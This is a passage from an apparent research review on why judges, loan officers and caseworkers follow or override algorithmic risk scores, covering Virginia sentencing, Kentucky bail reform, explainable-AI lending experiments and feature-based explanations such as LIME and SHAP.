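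Youth is therefore a reason for a longer sentence if the aim is to keep dangerous people off the streets, and for a shorter one if the aim is to give people what they deserve. Many courts pursue both aims, so the judge has to balance them. Stevenson and Slobogin give the example of an offender whose wish to please others makes him both more dangerous and less culpable. A judge might decide that treatment in the community can deal with the danger, and that the offender's unformed character calls for a lighter sentence.

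A judge who wants to discount youth may be rejecting a large part of the score. Stevenson and Slobogin estimate that age alone explains almost 60 percent of the variation in COMPAS's score for violent reoffending. Sawyer (2018) summarizes their work in *Breaking open the “black box”* and notes that 18-year-olds score about twice as high, on average, as 40-year-olds.

To apply her principle properly, the judge also has to know how much age contributed to the score. Stevenson and Slobogin worry that the label "high risk" suggests bad character as well as danger. A judge who doesn't realize that the label comes mainly from a defendant's age may blame him for being young. They compare this to *Huckaby v. Florida*, a murder case in which the trial court accepted the defendant's mental illness as a reason for mercy but sentenced him to death partly because the killing was especially gruesome. Florida's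 supreme court reversed the sentence because the illness had caused the gruesomeness. Judges who use risk scores in sentencing could easily make a similar mistake. In a survey of Virginia judges that Sawyer cites, only 29 percent were "very familiar" with the risk tool they used.

Courts also don't treat young defendants as consistently as the legal principle suggests. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review by Wu and Spohn (2009) of about 60 studies of age and sentence length. Older offenders received longer sentences in 40 percent of the studies and shorter ones in 57 percent, although the differences were less evident in studies with better statistical controls. So we can't assume that a judge who departs from a young defendant's score does so out of mercy.

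### Sentencing in Virginia

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing. The state wanted to divert a quarter of its nonviolent offenders from jail and prison, and its sentencing commission designed a points-based score to identify the safest 25 percent. From July 2002, courts statewide used the score for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions, if the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. When a defendant's score was below the cutoff, the cover sheet of the paperwork recommended an alternative punishment, usually probation, or a shorter jail term in place of prison.

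The score depends heavily on age. According to Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft of the paper, being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been incarcerated as an adult five or more times adds only 9. Defendants aged 23 or older were 15 percentage points more likely to be classified as low risk than younger defendants with the same guidelines sentence.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the recommendations affected sentences by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups had similar scores and records, but only those below the cutoff were recommended for diversion. The defendants below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) puts the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7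 months.

Judges still diverted only 44 percent of the people the tool recommended for diversion. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the strictest judges diverted around 20 percent of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70 percent. Leniency toward young offenders can't explain the overrides in which judges chose not to divert, because each one made the sentence harsher than the tool recommended.

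The view that overrides express what ought to count helps explain how judges treated defendants above the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after July 2002 for defendants who were eligible for the score and those who weren't. They then compared the change for defendants under 23 with the change for older defendants. They also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

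| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older defendants | Actual | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Sentence length | about 12% longer | about 53% longer |

Judges therefore allowed only about a quarter of the increase that the recommendations implied. They did this by diverting young defendants with high scores, even though Virginia requires a written justification for a sentence outside the guidelines. This leniency is more striking because it took more effort than refusing to divert a low-risk defendant, which required no justification since the ordinary guidelines sentence was still available.

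But young defendants still did worse under the tool than before it. Judges may have learned from the scores that young offenders were riskier than they had thought, and sentenced them more harshly. They may also have given young defendants their usual discount without realizing that age had raised the score, which is what Stevenson and Slobogin feared. In that case, the sentences would be harsher than the judges' own principles required.

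### The cost of sparing the young

The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to the judges' leniency towards young defendants. They also considered whether prison made people more likely to reoffend, which would cancel out the benefit of locking up riskier people, but in the 2019 draft they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

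A poor tool could also explain the lack of gains. The score's AUC was only 0.579, not much better than guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more information, including race and exact age, but its AUC was 0.591. Reoffending was hard to predict among people with fairly similar offences. A judge who departs from a score this weak gives up less safety than one who departs from a very accurate score.

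Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for the young. The effect depends on how adherence is defined, because the tool recommends an alternative punishment without fixing its length, and the appendix gives four versions. If every low-risk defendant had served no time, the share of eligible defendants going to jail or prison would have fallen by 19 percentage points. The share would have risen by 5 points if low-risk defendants facing prison had served 12 months in jail, those facing jail had served no time, and high-risk defendants had received the average sentence that judges gave to similar people. Sentences would have been shorter overall in all four versions, by 12 to 51 percent.

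The benefit and the drawback come from different recommendations, so judges could have diverted more of the low-risk defendants while continuing to spare the young defendants with high scores. The normative view supports the leniency towards the young, but it doesn't obviously justify the low diversion rate.

Stevenson and Doleac also think that earlier researchers may have mistaken judges' leniency towards the young for poor prediction. They expect that the same reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions, although the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied didn't allow judges to act on it.

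### Principle or bias

Traits other than age also predicted how judges departed from the score. The appendix compares defendants with the same risk score, guidelines sentence and judge. It also controls for their risk as estimated by the researchers' own model, which used race and exact age. The last column of the table converts the resulting estimates into percentages.

The middle column shows what we would expect if judges simply refused to count an input. A judge who ignores age will be more lenient to a young defendant than to an older one with the same score, because the young defendant's record must be better. The reverse is true of an input that lowers the score. If a woman has the same score as a man despite receiving fewer points for her gender, she must have more points from something else, so a judge who ignored gender would sentence her more harshly. (The column assumes that Virginia's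 tool gives fewer points to women and married people, and more to the unemployed.)

| Trait | Expected sentence if judges ignored the input | Actual sentence, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | Shorter | 23% shorter |
| Unemployed | Shorter | 7% shorter |
| Female | Longer | 12% shorter |
| Married | Longer | 8% shorter |
| Black | No difference, since race isn't an input | 13% longer |

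The results for youth and unemployment fit the idea that judges refuse to punish people for something other than their conduct. The results for women and married people don't fit it, because judges seem to have favored both groups even more than the tool did. They may have been thinking of the defendants' families, or they may have found these defendants more sympathetic.

The result for race is the most troubling. It could be explained by an inaccurate belief that Black defendants reoffend more often than their scores imply, by hostility, or by something missing from the data, such as a difference in how well defence lawyers bargained. An accurate belief of that kind doesn't explain it, because adding the model that used race left the gap almost unchanged. In the 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool had increased racial disparities across the state, but disparities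 increased in the courts that responded to it most. This was partly because judges there were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a similar finding by the researcher Ho. When the tool recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges were more likely to deny it to Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants. Ho suggests that judges should pause and reconsider when they deviate from the tool's advice, and be aware of unconscious bias.

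The evidence that judges are more lenient with young defendants is of the same statistical kind as the evidence that they are harsher with Black defendants, since both show people with the same risk score receiving different sentences. We call leniency toward the young a principle because courts have openly defended it for decades, and we call harshness toward Black defendants a bias because hardly anyone would defend it. That distinction seems right, but it comes from law and ethics, not from the sentencing data. Anyone who wants to protect judges' freedom to be lenient with the young therefore has to accept the risk that judges will also use that freedom to treat Black defendants more harshly.

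A score can also weaken a judge's sympathy for a defendant. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked practising judges to sentence a defendant in a written case and varied whether he was relatively poor and whether the judges saw a risk assessment. The assessment made judges more likely to incarcerate the poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate the more affluent one. In their 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that it may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people. Poverty, like youth, can raise predicted risk and also give a judge a reason for leniency. The assessment here seems to have drawn judges' attention to the risk and away from the reason for leniency.

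### Lenders who learn why a borrower looks risky

Researchers have to infer Virginia judges' motives from the sentences the judges impose. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, instead ran an experiment that varied what people knew about the inputs. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and their decisions could affect real loans of $10,000. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online and showed them pairs of loan requests from unemployed borrowers who needed money for living expenses. An AI system put one borrower's risk of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow its recommendation and approve only one loan, or override it and approve both.

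Chan also varied the explanation. The study's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), describes three versions. The first was a vague account of how the system worked. The second added how the borrower's finances had contributed to the high predicted risk, and the third also added the contributions of race and gender. Chan calculated these contributions using SHAP, a method that averages how much an input changes the prediction across all possible combinations of the other inputs.

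Participants were more likely to override the system when the explanation revealed that it had penalized non-White or female borrowers. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6 percent, which implies that the override rate rose from about 18 to 26 percent. Most participants still followed the recommendation after learning that race and gender had affected it.

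Chan also asked participants to estimate how the loans would perform and rewarded them for accuracy. The effect on overrides remained when he controlled for these estimates, so a belief that the system was wrong about the borrower doesn't seem to explain it. The high predicted risk also makes that explanation less likely, because even someone who thought the system had doubled the true risk would expect the second borrower to default nearly half the time.

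The results are less clear about what the participants objected to. They may have thought that race and gender should never count, or they may have wanted to compensate a borrower for discrimination. They might have reacted differently if the system had favoured non-White or female borrowers, since support for using race in Nyarko and colleagues' surveys rose with the share of Black defendants who would be released. The participants were also online workers who could be generous with a lender's money, and overriding the system let them help another person in need without taking the loan away from the first.

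### Preferring not to know

Many people avoided the information that might have led them to object. Chan let some participants choose whether to see the prediction and the explanation. Roughly 80 percent chose to see the predicted risks, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction, which could help them earn the bonus. But they were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when Chan had hinted that it might involve race and gender.

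Participants didn't avoid the explanation only to save time. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, which the registered plan describes as whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. The gap also faded when he presented the explanation as purely financial. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance. Participants who didn't know that the system had penalized a borrower for her race could follow its advice, keep their chance of the bonus and avoid feeling that they had discriminated.

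This result suggests that the belief matters to people but that many don't hold it very firmly. Someone who didn't care about race and gender would have no reason to avoid learning about them, while someone determined not to discriminate would want to know when the system did. The people who avoided the explanation seem to fall in between, and a dollar was enough to change the choice some of them made. But an 8.8-point difference means that the bonus left most people's choices unchanged.

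Participants were less forgiving of other people. They could pay to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation to earn more. On average, they took away 13.3 percent of that person's earnings, and their penalties were 51 percent higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. However, punishing was very cheap, since taking away a dollar cost one cent under the registered plan.

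A judge can avoid asking how many of the points in a 22-year-old defendant's score come from his age, much as Chan's participants could avoid an explanation, even though she can't avoid knowing how old he is. This would let her follow a recommendation to detain him without confronting her own view that youth shouldn't count. The low share of Virginia judges who were very familiar with their tool is consistent with this, but lack of time or training could explain it just as well.

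People may also skip an explanation because they don't see how useful it is. In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict between money and fairness and asked participants to predict whether a borrower had repaid. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that would show whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate.

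This private information should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap was responsible for the label, participants would have good reason to think the risk was too high, and if it wasn't, the certificate would matter much less. But the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. So someone who declines to look at a model's inputs may not have realized that they would help her decide whether to override the score, rather than be trying to protect her conscience.

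### Objections to the whole algorithm

An objection to one input can also affect whether people want an algorithm to decide at all. *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2024) reports an online experiment in which participants acting as workers chose whether an algorithm or another participant, acting as a manager, would decide between them and another worker for a job. In the basic version, workers chose the manager more often than the algorithm. They chose the algorithm more often when they knew it did not use gender, but giving them details of how it worked did not have the same effect.

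This is good evidence that beliefs about a specific input matter more than transparency in general, at least for the people an algorithm will judge. It's weaker evidence of a moral principle, because a woman who expects the algorithm to mark her down for her gender has a selfish reason to prefer one that ignores gender. Managers could choose whether to let the algorithm decide for them, and they became more willing to do so after getting feedback on how well they had been choosing workers themselves. Many had been overconfident, so at least part of their reluctance came from a belief about their own ability rather than an objection to the inputs.

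### Separating "should not count" from "does not predict"

Three judges could each release the 22-year-old with a score of 47 for a different reason. The first uses a cutoff of 49 for young defendants. The second thinks age shouldn't count, so subtracts its 15 points and compares the remaining 32 with the usual cutoff of 35. The third does the same because she thinks youth has no connection with misconduct. All three will release young defendants with up to three missed court dates and detain those with four. Only their forecasts differ, with the third judge putting the 22-year-old's risk at 32 percent and the others putting it at 47 percent.

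The Virginia study has data on sentences but not on judges' forecasts of reoffending, so it can't show what the judges believed. Controlling for a second risk score shows that their leniency towards young defendants didn't accurately correct the first score, but some judges may have thought, wrongly, that young offenders were no more likely to reoffend than older ones. In other cases, the beliefs that mattered may have been the prosecutors', because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence.

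The legal case for leniency for young people also combines the two kinds of belief. In *Miller v. Alabama*, the Supreme Court relied on young people's "diminished culpability and greater prospects for reform". The first is a judgement about blame, and the second is a prediction. A judge could accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend within three years, the period Virginia's tool covers, and still expect him to be law-abiding at 35. She would be disputing which period matters, not what the tool measures.

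Chan's experiment comes closest to separating moral beliefs from doubts about the prediction, because he measured participants' expectations as well as their decisions. But a few estimates from each person measure beliefs imperfectly. If the explanation made some participants doubt the prediction in a way that their estimates didn't capture, some of the remaining effect would be wrongly attributed to moral beliefs. The experiments by Skeem and colleagues and by Dargnies and colleagues are less helpful, because a sentencing decision or a preference for one decision-maker over another can reflect either kind of belief.

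People may also find it harder to separate forecasts from values than the example of the three judges suggests. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports experiments in which a risk assessment changed both how lay participants predicted risk and how they weighed it in their decisions. If a score makes risk seem more important, a judge may give youth less weight as a reason for mercy, even though her moral beliefs haven't changed.

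Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, tested directly whether people adjust their cutoffs when the stakes change. They asked 493 online participants to estimate the probability that a defendant would be rearrested and to give a yes-or-no prediction. Some participants earned 36 cents for correctly predicting a rearrest and 18 cents for correctly predicting none. For others the payments were the other way round, and a third group earned 27 cents for either. To earn the most, people in the first group should predict a rearrest whenever they think its probability is above one third:

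0.36 × *p* > 0.18 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/3

In the second group the best cutoff is two thirds, and in the third it is one half. A person could apply any of these cutoffs without changing her forecasts, as the judge with a higher cutoff for young defendants does. But the researchers found no evidence that the payments affected people's predictions. The payments were small, and the participants may have treated the yes-or-no question as a request for their honest opinion. A judge deciding whether to jail someone has much stronger reasons to think about the consequences of each kind of mistake.

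## The view that beliefs about inputs matter less than other causes

On a fourth view of overrides, people have opinions about a model's inputs, but whether they follow its score depends mainly on other things, such as how sure they are of their own judgement and who will be blamed if a decision turns out badly. Consistent with this view, most participants in Chan's lending experiment followed the AI's recommendation even after learning that race and gender had affected it.

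### Who chose the inputs

The most direct evidence for this view comes from *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025). In the study, 216 people in the UK judged 40 cases, half about whether a patient had cardiovascular disease and half about whether the home team had won a football match. Participants saw twelve facts about each case and knew that an AI system used only six of them, which were highlighted on the screen. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer if it was different, and could then change their own. They earned 20 pence for each correct answer.

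About half of the participants could choose, for each subject, whether an expert, an algorithm or both together would select the AI's six inputs. They chose both 48 percent of the time, the expert alone 32 percent and the algorithm alone 20 percent. The preference for experts over algorithms was clear only in medicine, where 37 percent chose the expert and 17 percent the algorithm. In football the shares were 28 and 24 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

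Kornowicz and Thommes let some participants choose one of three methods for selecting the AI's inputs and assigned the rest to a method at random. The AI used the same six inputs and gave the same advice under every method, so the methods differed only in who participants thought had selected the inputs. If that belief mattered, participants should have switched more often to advice from the methods that people preferred. They switched to the AI's advice in 45 percent of the cases where they disagreed with it, and neither the method nor being able to choose it made a detectable difference.

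These results are not very precise. The table shows the change in the chance of switching for each comparison, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates.

| Comparison | Change in switching | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of expert | −4 points | −11 to +3 |
| Both instead of expert | 0 points | −6 to +5 |
| Both instead of algorithm | +4 points | −3 to +11 |
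| Choosing the method instead of having no choice | +3 points | −4 to +9 |

In Chan's experiment, explanations that revealed a penalty for race or gender raised the override rate by 7.4 points. An effect of that size falls within three of these four intervals, so the intervals are good evidence against a very large effect, but not against one as large as Chan's. The analysis also combines people who chose a method with people who had no choice, and those who prefer experts may differ from those who prefer algorithms in ways that affect switching.

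Other factors predicted switching much better. Participants were 18 percentage points more likely to switch in medicine than in football, other things equal. They were also about 5 percentage points less likely to switch for every 10 points of extra confidence in their first answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither pattern reflects how good the advice was. When the AI and the participant disagreed, the AI was right 69 percent of the time in football and 53 percent in medicine, so people relied on it more where it was less useful. They had no feedback on their answers and no information about the AI's accuracy.

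Kornowicz and Thommes use the term "attitude-behaviour gap" for the difference between what people prefer and what they do. They cite a similar result by Rabinovitch and colleagues (2024), whose participants said they preferred a human adviser to an algorithm but used advice from both equally. They also cite an experiment by Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in which people became less averse to an algorithm when they could choose its training method, but not when they could change its inputs.

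However, a belief about who chose the inputs differs from a belief about the inputs themselves. Someone who thinks an expert chose them might infer that they are predictive, but participants could also look at the six inputs and judge for themselves. Kornowicz and Thommes suggest that this may be why the selection method had so little effect. The method was also easy to overlook, since the instructions printed in their 2024 preprint, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, mention it in a single sentence.

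The medical model used age, weight, body mass index, cholesterol and two blood pressure readings, but not smoking. Some participants may have rejected its advice because of this omission, like the user of the diabetes calculator who lost confidence when smoking made no difference to the predicted risk. The experiment could not detect this, because everyone saw the same inputs.

### Confidence in one's own judgement

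People might also rely too little on a model because they overrate themselves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this with an online fact-checking task in which participants judged whether statements were true or false. In some conditions, participants also saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it.

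This could be because participants underestimated the AI's accuracy or because they overestimated the accuracy of their own impressions. Agarwal and colleagues compared participants' answers with and without the AI's estimates, and used the difference to work out how participants combined the two sources. They found that participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI and too much weight to their own impressions.

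Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and a participant's own reading of a statement justifies a 60 percent chance that it is true. She overrates her reading and puts the chance at 80 percent. The AI's estimate, based on independent evidence, is 30 percent. If she had started from 60 percent, correctly combining it with the AI's estimate would give 39 percent, and she would call the statement false. Because she starts from 80 percent, the same calculation gives 63 percent, and she calls it true.

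Her weight of advice is only about 0.34, compared with 0.70 for someone who started from 60. She would look as if she distrusted the AI, although she gave its estimate exactly the weight it deserved. Teaching her more about the AI's inputs wouldn't correct this mistake, because she has no false belief about the AI. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The finding conflicts with the radiologist experiment, where radiologists gave too little weight to the AI under the best-fitting model. The two experiments involved very different people and tasks, so overconfidence may be the main problem in one setting and not in the other. The fact-checking estimates also assume that all participants combined the two sources in the same way. Mistakes in combining the sources caused at least 7.7 percent of participants' wrong answers, but because this is only a lower bound, we can't tell from it how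 much accuracy people lost through overconfidence.

In practice, overconfidence can also be hard to separate from beliefs about inputs. The judge who thinks youth deserves 5 points instead of 15 may be overconfident in that belief. The belief makes a 20-year-old's score look too high to her, and her confidence affects how far she departs from the score.

### Cover from blame

Officials may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky that separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. The state's pretrial score ran from 0 to 24 points. Court officers told judges by phone whether a defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the number of points. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without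 money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The score and its inputs stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law took effect, judges set no money bail for about 31 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Afterward, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

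The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of this increase may have come from judges hearing it for the first time. To allow for this, Albright compared defendants whose scores were just above or just below the cutoffs between levels.

At the border between moderate and high risk, both the label and the recommendation change. Before the law, defendants just below this border were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. Defendants just above the border avoided money bail 16 percent of the time, so the 6.2-point increase in the gap is about 40 percent of their rate.

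At the border between low and moderate risk, only the label changes. The gap there grew only from 7.9 to 9.9 points after the law. It would have started near zero if judges had been ignoring the labels, so the result suggests that they were already using them in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for other factors, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases.

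The recommendation gave most judges no new information about risk, since it followed automatically from the risk level, which they already knew. Albright argues that it mattered because it changed who would take the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public sees a mistake, but nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done. A judge who followed the legislature's recommendation can share the blame with the legislature.

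Suppose a judge using the invented pretrial score counts jailing a defendant as a loss of 35 units and expects 100 units of blame if someone she releases commits misconduct. She will release defendants whose risk is below 35 percent. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame to 70 units, she will release anyone recommended for release whose risk is below 50 percent. A 30-year-old with five missed court dates has a score of 40. She would jail him without the recommendation and release him with it, although her beliefs about missed dates are the same in both cases.

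Albright did not measure how much judges feared blame, and other explanations are possible. Some judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or may have found it easier to follow a recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. Many overrides also remain to be explained, since Albright estimates that judges still set money bail for about half of the defendants for whom the law recommended against it.

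Fear of blame can also be mistaken for a belief about an input. A judge might detain a defendant on parole because a new crime by a parolee would look especially bad in the newspapers, even if she thinks the score gives parole the right weight. Albright notes that fear of blame might explain why the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study became harsher after hearing an unrelated violent case. Those judges reacted most strongly when the next defendants were on probation or parole, which looked earlier in this report like a temporary change in a belief about that input. Fear of blame might also help explain why federal probation officers so often override the scores of people convicted of sexual offences.

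### Exposure to blame

Scores can also make officials more vulnerable to blame. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in 2013 and 2014 with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. A model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed. It used about 250 variables, including the caseworker's assessment of the person's motivation and self-confidence. Caseworkers first recorded their own forecasts and then saw the model's prediction for a random half of their clients.

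The canton wanted caseworkers to give early support to people at risk of long unemployment, but caseworkers gave more attention to people with good prospects. When the model predicted that someone would find work within 90 days, seeing the prediction made caseworkers about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. These clients were also about 7 percentage points more likely to leave unemployment for a job within three months. For people predicted to take longer, seeing the prediction had little effect on either outcome. Caseworkers responded most strongly when they had also expected the person to find work quickly.

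Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting themselves. Their supervisors monitored how quickly clients found work. If a client stays unemployed for a long time, a caseworker can usually say the case was difficult, but that excuse is less convincing if a model predicted a quick return to work.

In the simplest version of their model, supervisors expect each case to end within *κp* days, where *p* is the prediction and *κ* is a fixed number. The caseworker expects the case to last *b* days without extra effort, and effort *e* shortens this to *b*(1 − *e*). The least effort that meets the supervisor's expectation is therefore

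*e* = 1 − *κp*/*b*

For example, let *κ* be 1.2 and suppose a caseworker expects a client to be unemployed for 100 days. If the prediction is 75 days, her supervisor will expect the case to end within 90, so she has to shorten it by 10 percent. If the prediction is 50 days, she has to shorten it by 40 percent. If it is 150 days, she doesn't have to do anything extra. But if she expects the client to be unemployed for 300 days and the prediction is 50, she would have to shorten the case by 80 percent, and she may decide that trying is pointless. That would explain why caseworkers responded most to optimistic predictions when they were optimistic themselves.

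The model's predictions were very poor, explaining less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3 percent for the caseworkers' own forecasts. Caseworkers didn't know how accurate the model was, so they may have responded to it because they believed it. But a caseworker who believed it and shared the canton's goal should have spent more time on people the model predicted would stay unemployed for a long time.

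The evidence for blame is again indirect. Arni and Körtner did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions, and they don't know which clients caseworkers thought an extra meeting would help most. They do have evidence against a general preference for easy clients, because without predictions, caseworkers held no more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly than with others. Only the timing of meetings clearly changed. Caseworkers imposed sanctions, assigned training programmes and set application requirements much as before.

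In Kentucky, judges could defend a bad outcome by citing the recommendation they had followed. In Fribourg, the model gave caseworkers a prediction but no recommendation to cite, and their supervisors could judge them against the prediction. An official's use of a score may therefore depend on whether others later judge the decision or its outcome.

### Familiar errors, labels and race

People also seem to care about what kinds of errors a machine makes. In experiments with 901 participants, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, found that people were more likely to accept advice that contradicted them if it came from a system whose errors resembled human ones. Participants also thought such systems were more accurate. Systems with less humanlike errors still had more influence overall, because they disagreed with people more often.

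Beliefs about inputs may partly explain this. A model that weights inputs roughly as people would tends to make the same mistakes they would. A judge who prefers such a model may do so simply because its scores match her own view of what predicts misconduct.

The label on a score can matter even when the number stays the same, as Logg and colleagues found when they attributed identical advice to an algorithm or to other people. People may also treat harsh and lenient errors differently. The Maryland judges, for example, seemed more willing to correct recommendations that were mistakenly harsh. A judge who wants a reason to be lenient could correct harsh recommendations without having any opinion about the inputs.

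People may also be unable to tell when they should follow a model. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict defendants' risk with the help of a risk assessment. Participants could not reliably judge the assessment's accuracy or their own. They also responded to the assessment differently depending on the defendant's race. It led to higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

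Prejudice could produce this difference without any considered belief about the model. But the difference could also come from a belief about an input, if some participants thought that race predicts rearrest and that the assessment didn't account for it enough.

### Whether other causes leave room for beliefs

All these studies give reasons to think that other causes affect reliance. They provide much less evidence that beliefs about inputs have a weak effect, because most of the researchers neither varied nor measured those beliefs. In Kentucky, for example, the inputs stayed the same when the new recommendations were introduced. That helps to show that the recommendations had their own effect, but it can't show how judges would have responded to different inputs.

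Studies that varied what people knew about a model's inputs have sometimes found effects similar in size to those of other causes. Chan's explanations increased overrides by about 41 percent, close to the increase in lenient bail that Albright attributes to recommendations. These figures come from different decisions by different people, so comparing them can't establish which cause is stronger in general. Forecasters in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study also made better use of an algorithm's predictions once they knew which features it used.

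The causes can also work together. Suppose the judge who thinks youth deserves only 5 points has to decide about a 20-year-old with one missed court date. His score is 39, with a recommendation to detain, but her own estimate is 32. She may still detain him if she expects to be blamed for releasing him against the recommendation. In a court where an override carries little risk for her, she may act on her belief about youth and release him.

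A researcher who compared the two courts would correctly conclude that blame explains the override, since the judge's beliefs are the same in both. Another researcher, working only in the second court, might compare the 20-year-old with a 30-year-old who has five missed dates and a score of 40. The judge's own estimate for the 30-year-old is 43, because she thinks the model gives older defendants too few points. She would detain him and release the 20-year-old, although their scores are almost the same and neither decision carries much risk for her. This researcher would also be correct to conclude that the judge's belief about youth explains the override.

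## What happens when decision-makers are shown how inputs drive a score

Researchers can test whether a judge's belief about youth affects her decision by changing the belief and seeing whether the decision changes. Explaining the score to her might change the belief. If beliefs about inputs guide overrides, people who see how the inputs drive a score should override different scores than people who see only the number do. If the beliefs are also sound, their decisions should improve.

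The four views of overrides predict different results from explaining how inputs drive a score. If overrides correct for what the model leaves out, an explanation should help people override more of the wrong scores and fewer of the right ones. If overrides express people's views about what ought to count, people should override more when they see an input they object to, whether or not the score is accurate. If beliefs about inputs mostly lead to mistakes, an explanation will give people more to disagree with without making them more accurate. If other causes matter more than beliefs about inputs, an explanation shouldn't change much.

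### What an explanation shows

The points table fully explains the invented pretrial score, but complex models have no such table, so researchers have developed methods that explain one prediction at a time. A feature-based explanation shows how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for producing one.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Changing a 22-year-old's age to 23 lowers the invented score by 15 points, so LIME would attribute about 15 points to his youth.

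SHAP, which Chan used in the lending experiment, measures how far each input moves a score from the average prediction. Suppose again that 30 percent of defendants are under 23 and that the average defendant has missed 0.5 court dates. The average score is then 26.5. For a 22-year-old who has never missed a date, SHAP would show +10.5 for youth and −2 for missed dates, which together bring the score from 26.5 to 35. A judge who thought the model adds 10.5 points for youth would form a false weight belief.

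Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss*, discuss this difficulty and a second one, which is that SHAP divides credit among closely related inputs. If the pretrial model also used whether a defendant still lived with his parents, SHAP could assign some of age's contribution to that input, and age would look less important than it is.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to give another result. For a 30-year-old with four missed dates, the explanation would be that the model would have recommended release if he had missed only three. For the 22-year-old with none, the only possible explanation would be that he would have to be older. An interval counterfactual gives ranges instead of a single alternative, for example that the model recommends release for anyone aged 23 or over with zero to three missed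 dates.

Like the points table, all these explanations describe only the model, but Wan and colleagues warn that people easily read them as claims about the world. For example, someone who learns that being over 56 raised a jobseeker's score may conclude that being over 56 causes long-term unemployment.

### Gendered words and task words

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested whether people override a model more when it seems to use an objectionable input. They recruited 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Every participant saw an AI recommendation and earned 5 pence for each correct answer.

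A third of the participants saw only the recommendation. For another third, LIME also highlighted the words that mattered most to a model trained on task words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlighting from a model trained on words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obviously gendered words such as "dance" and "engineering".

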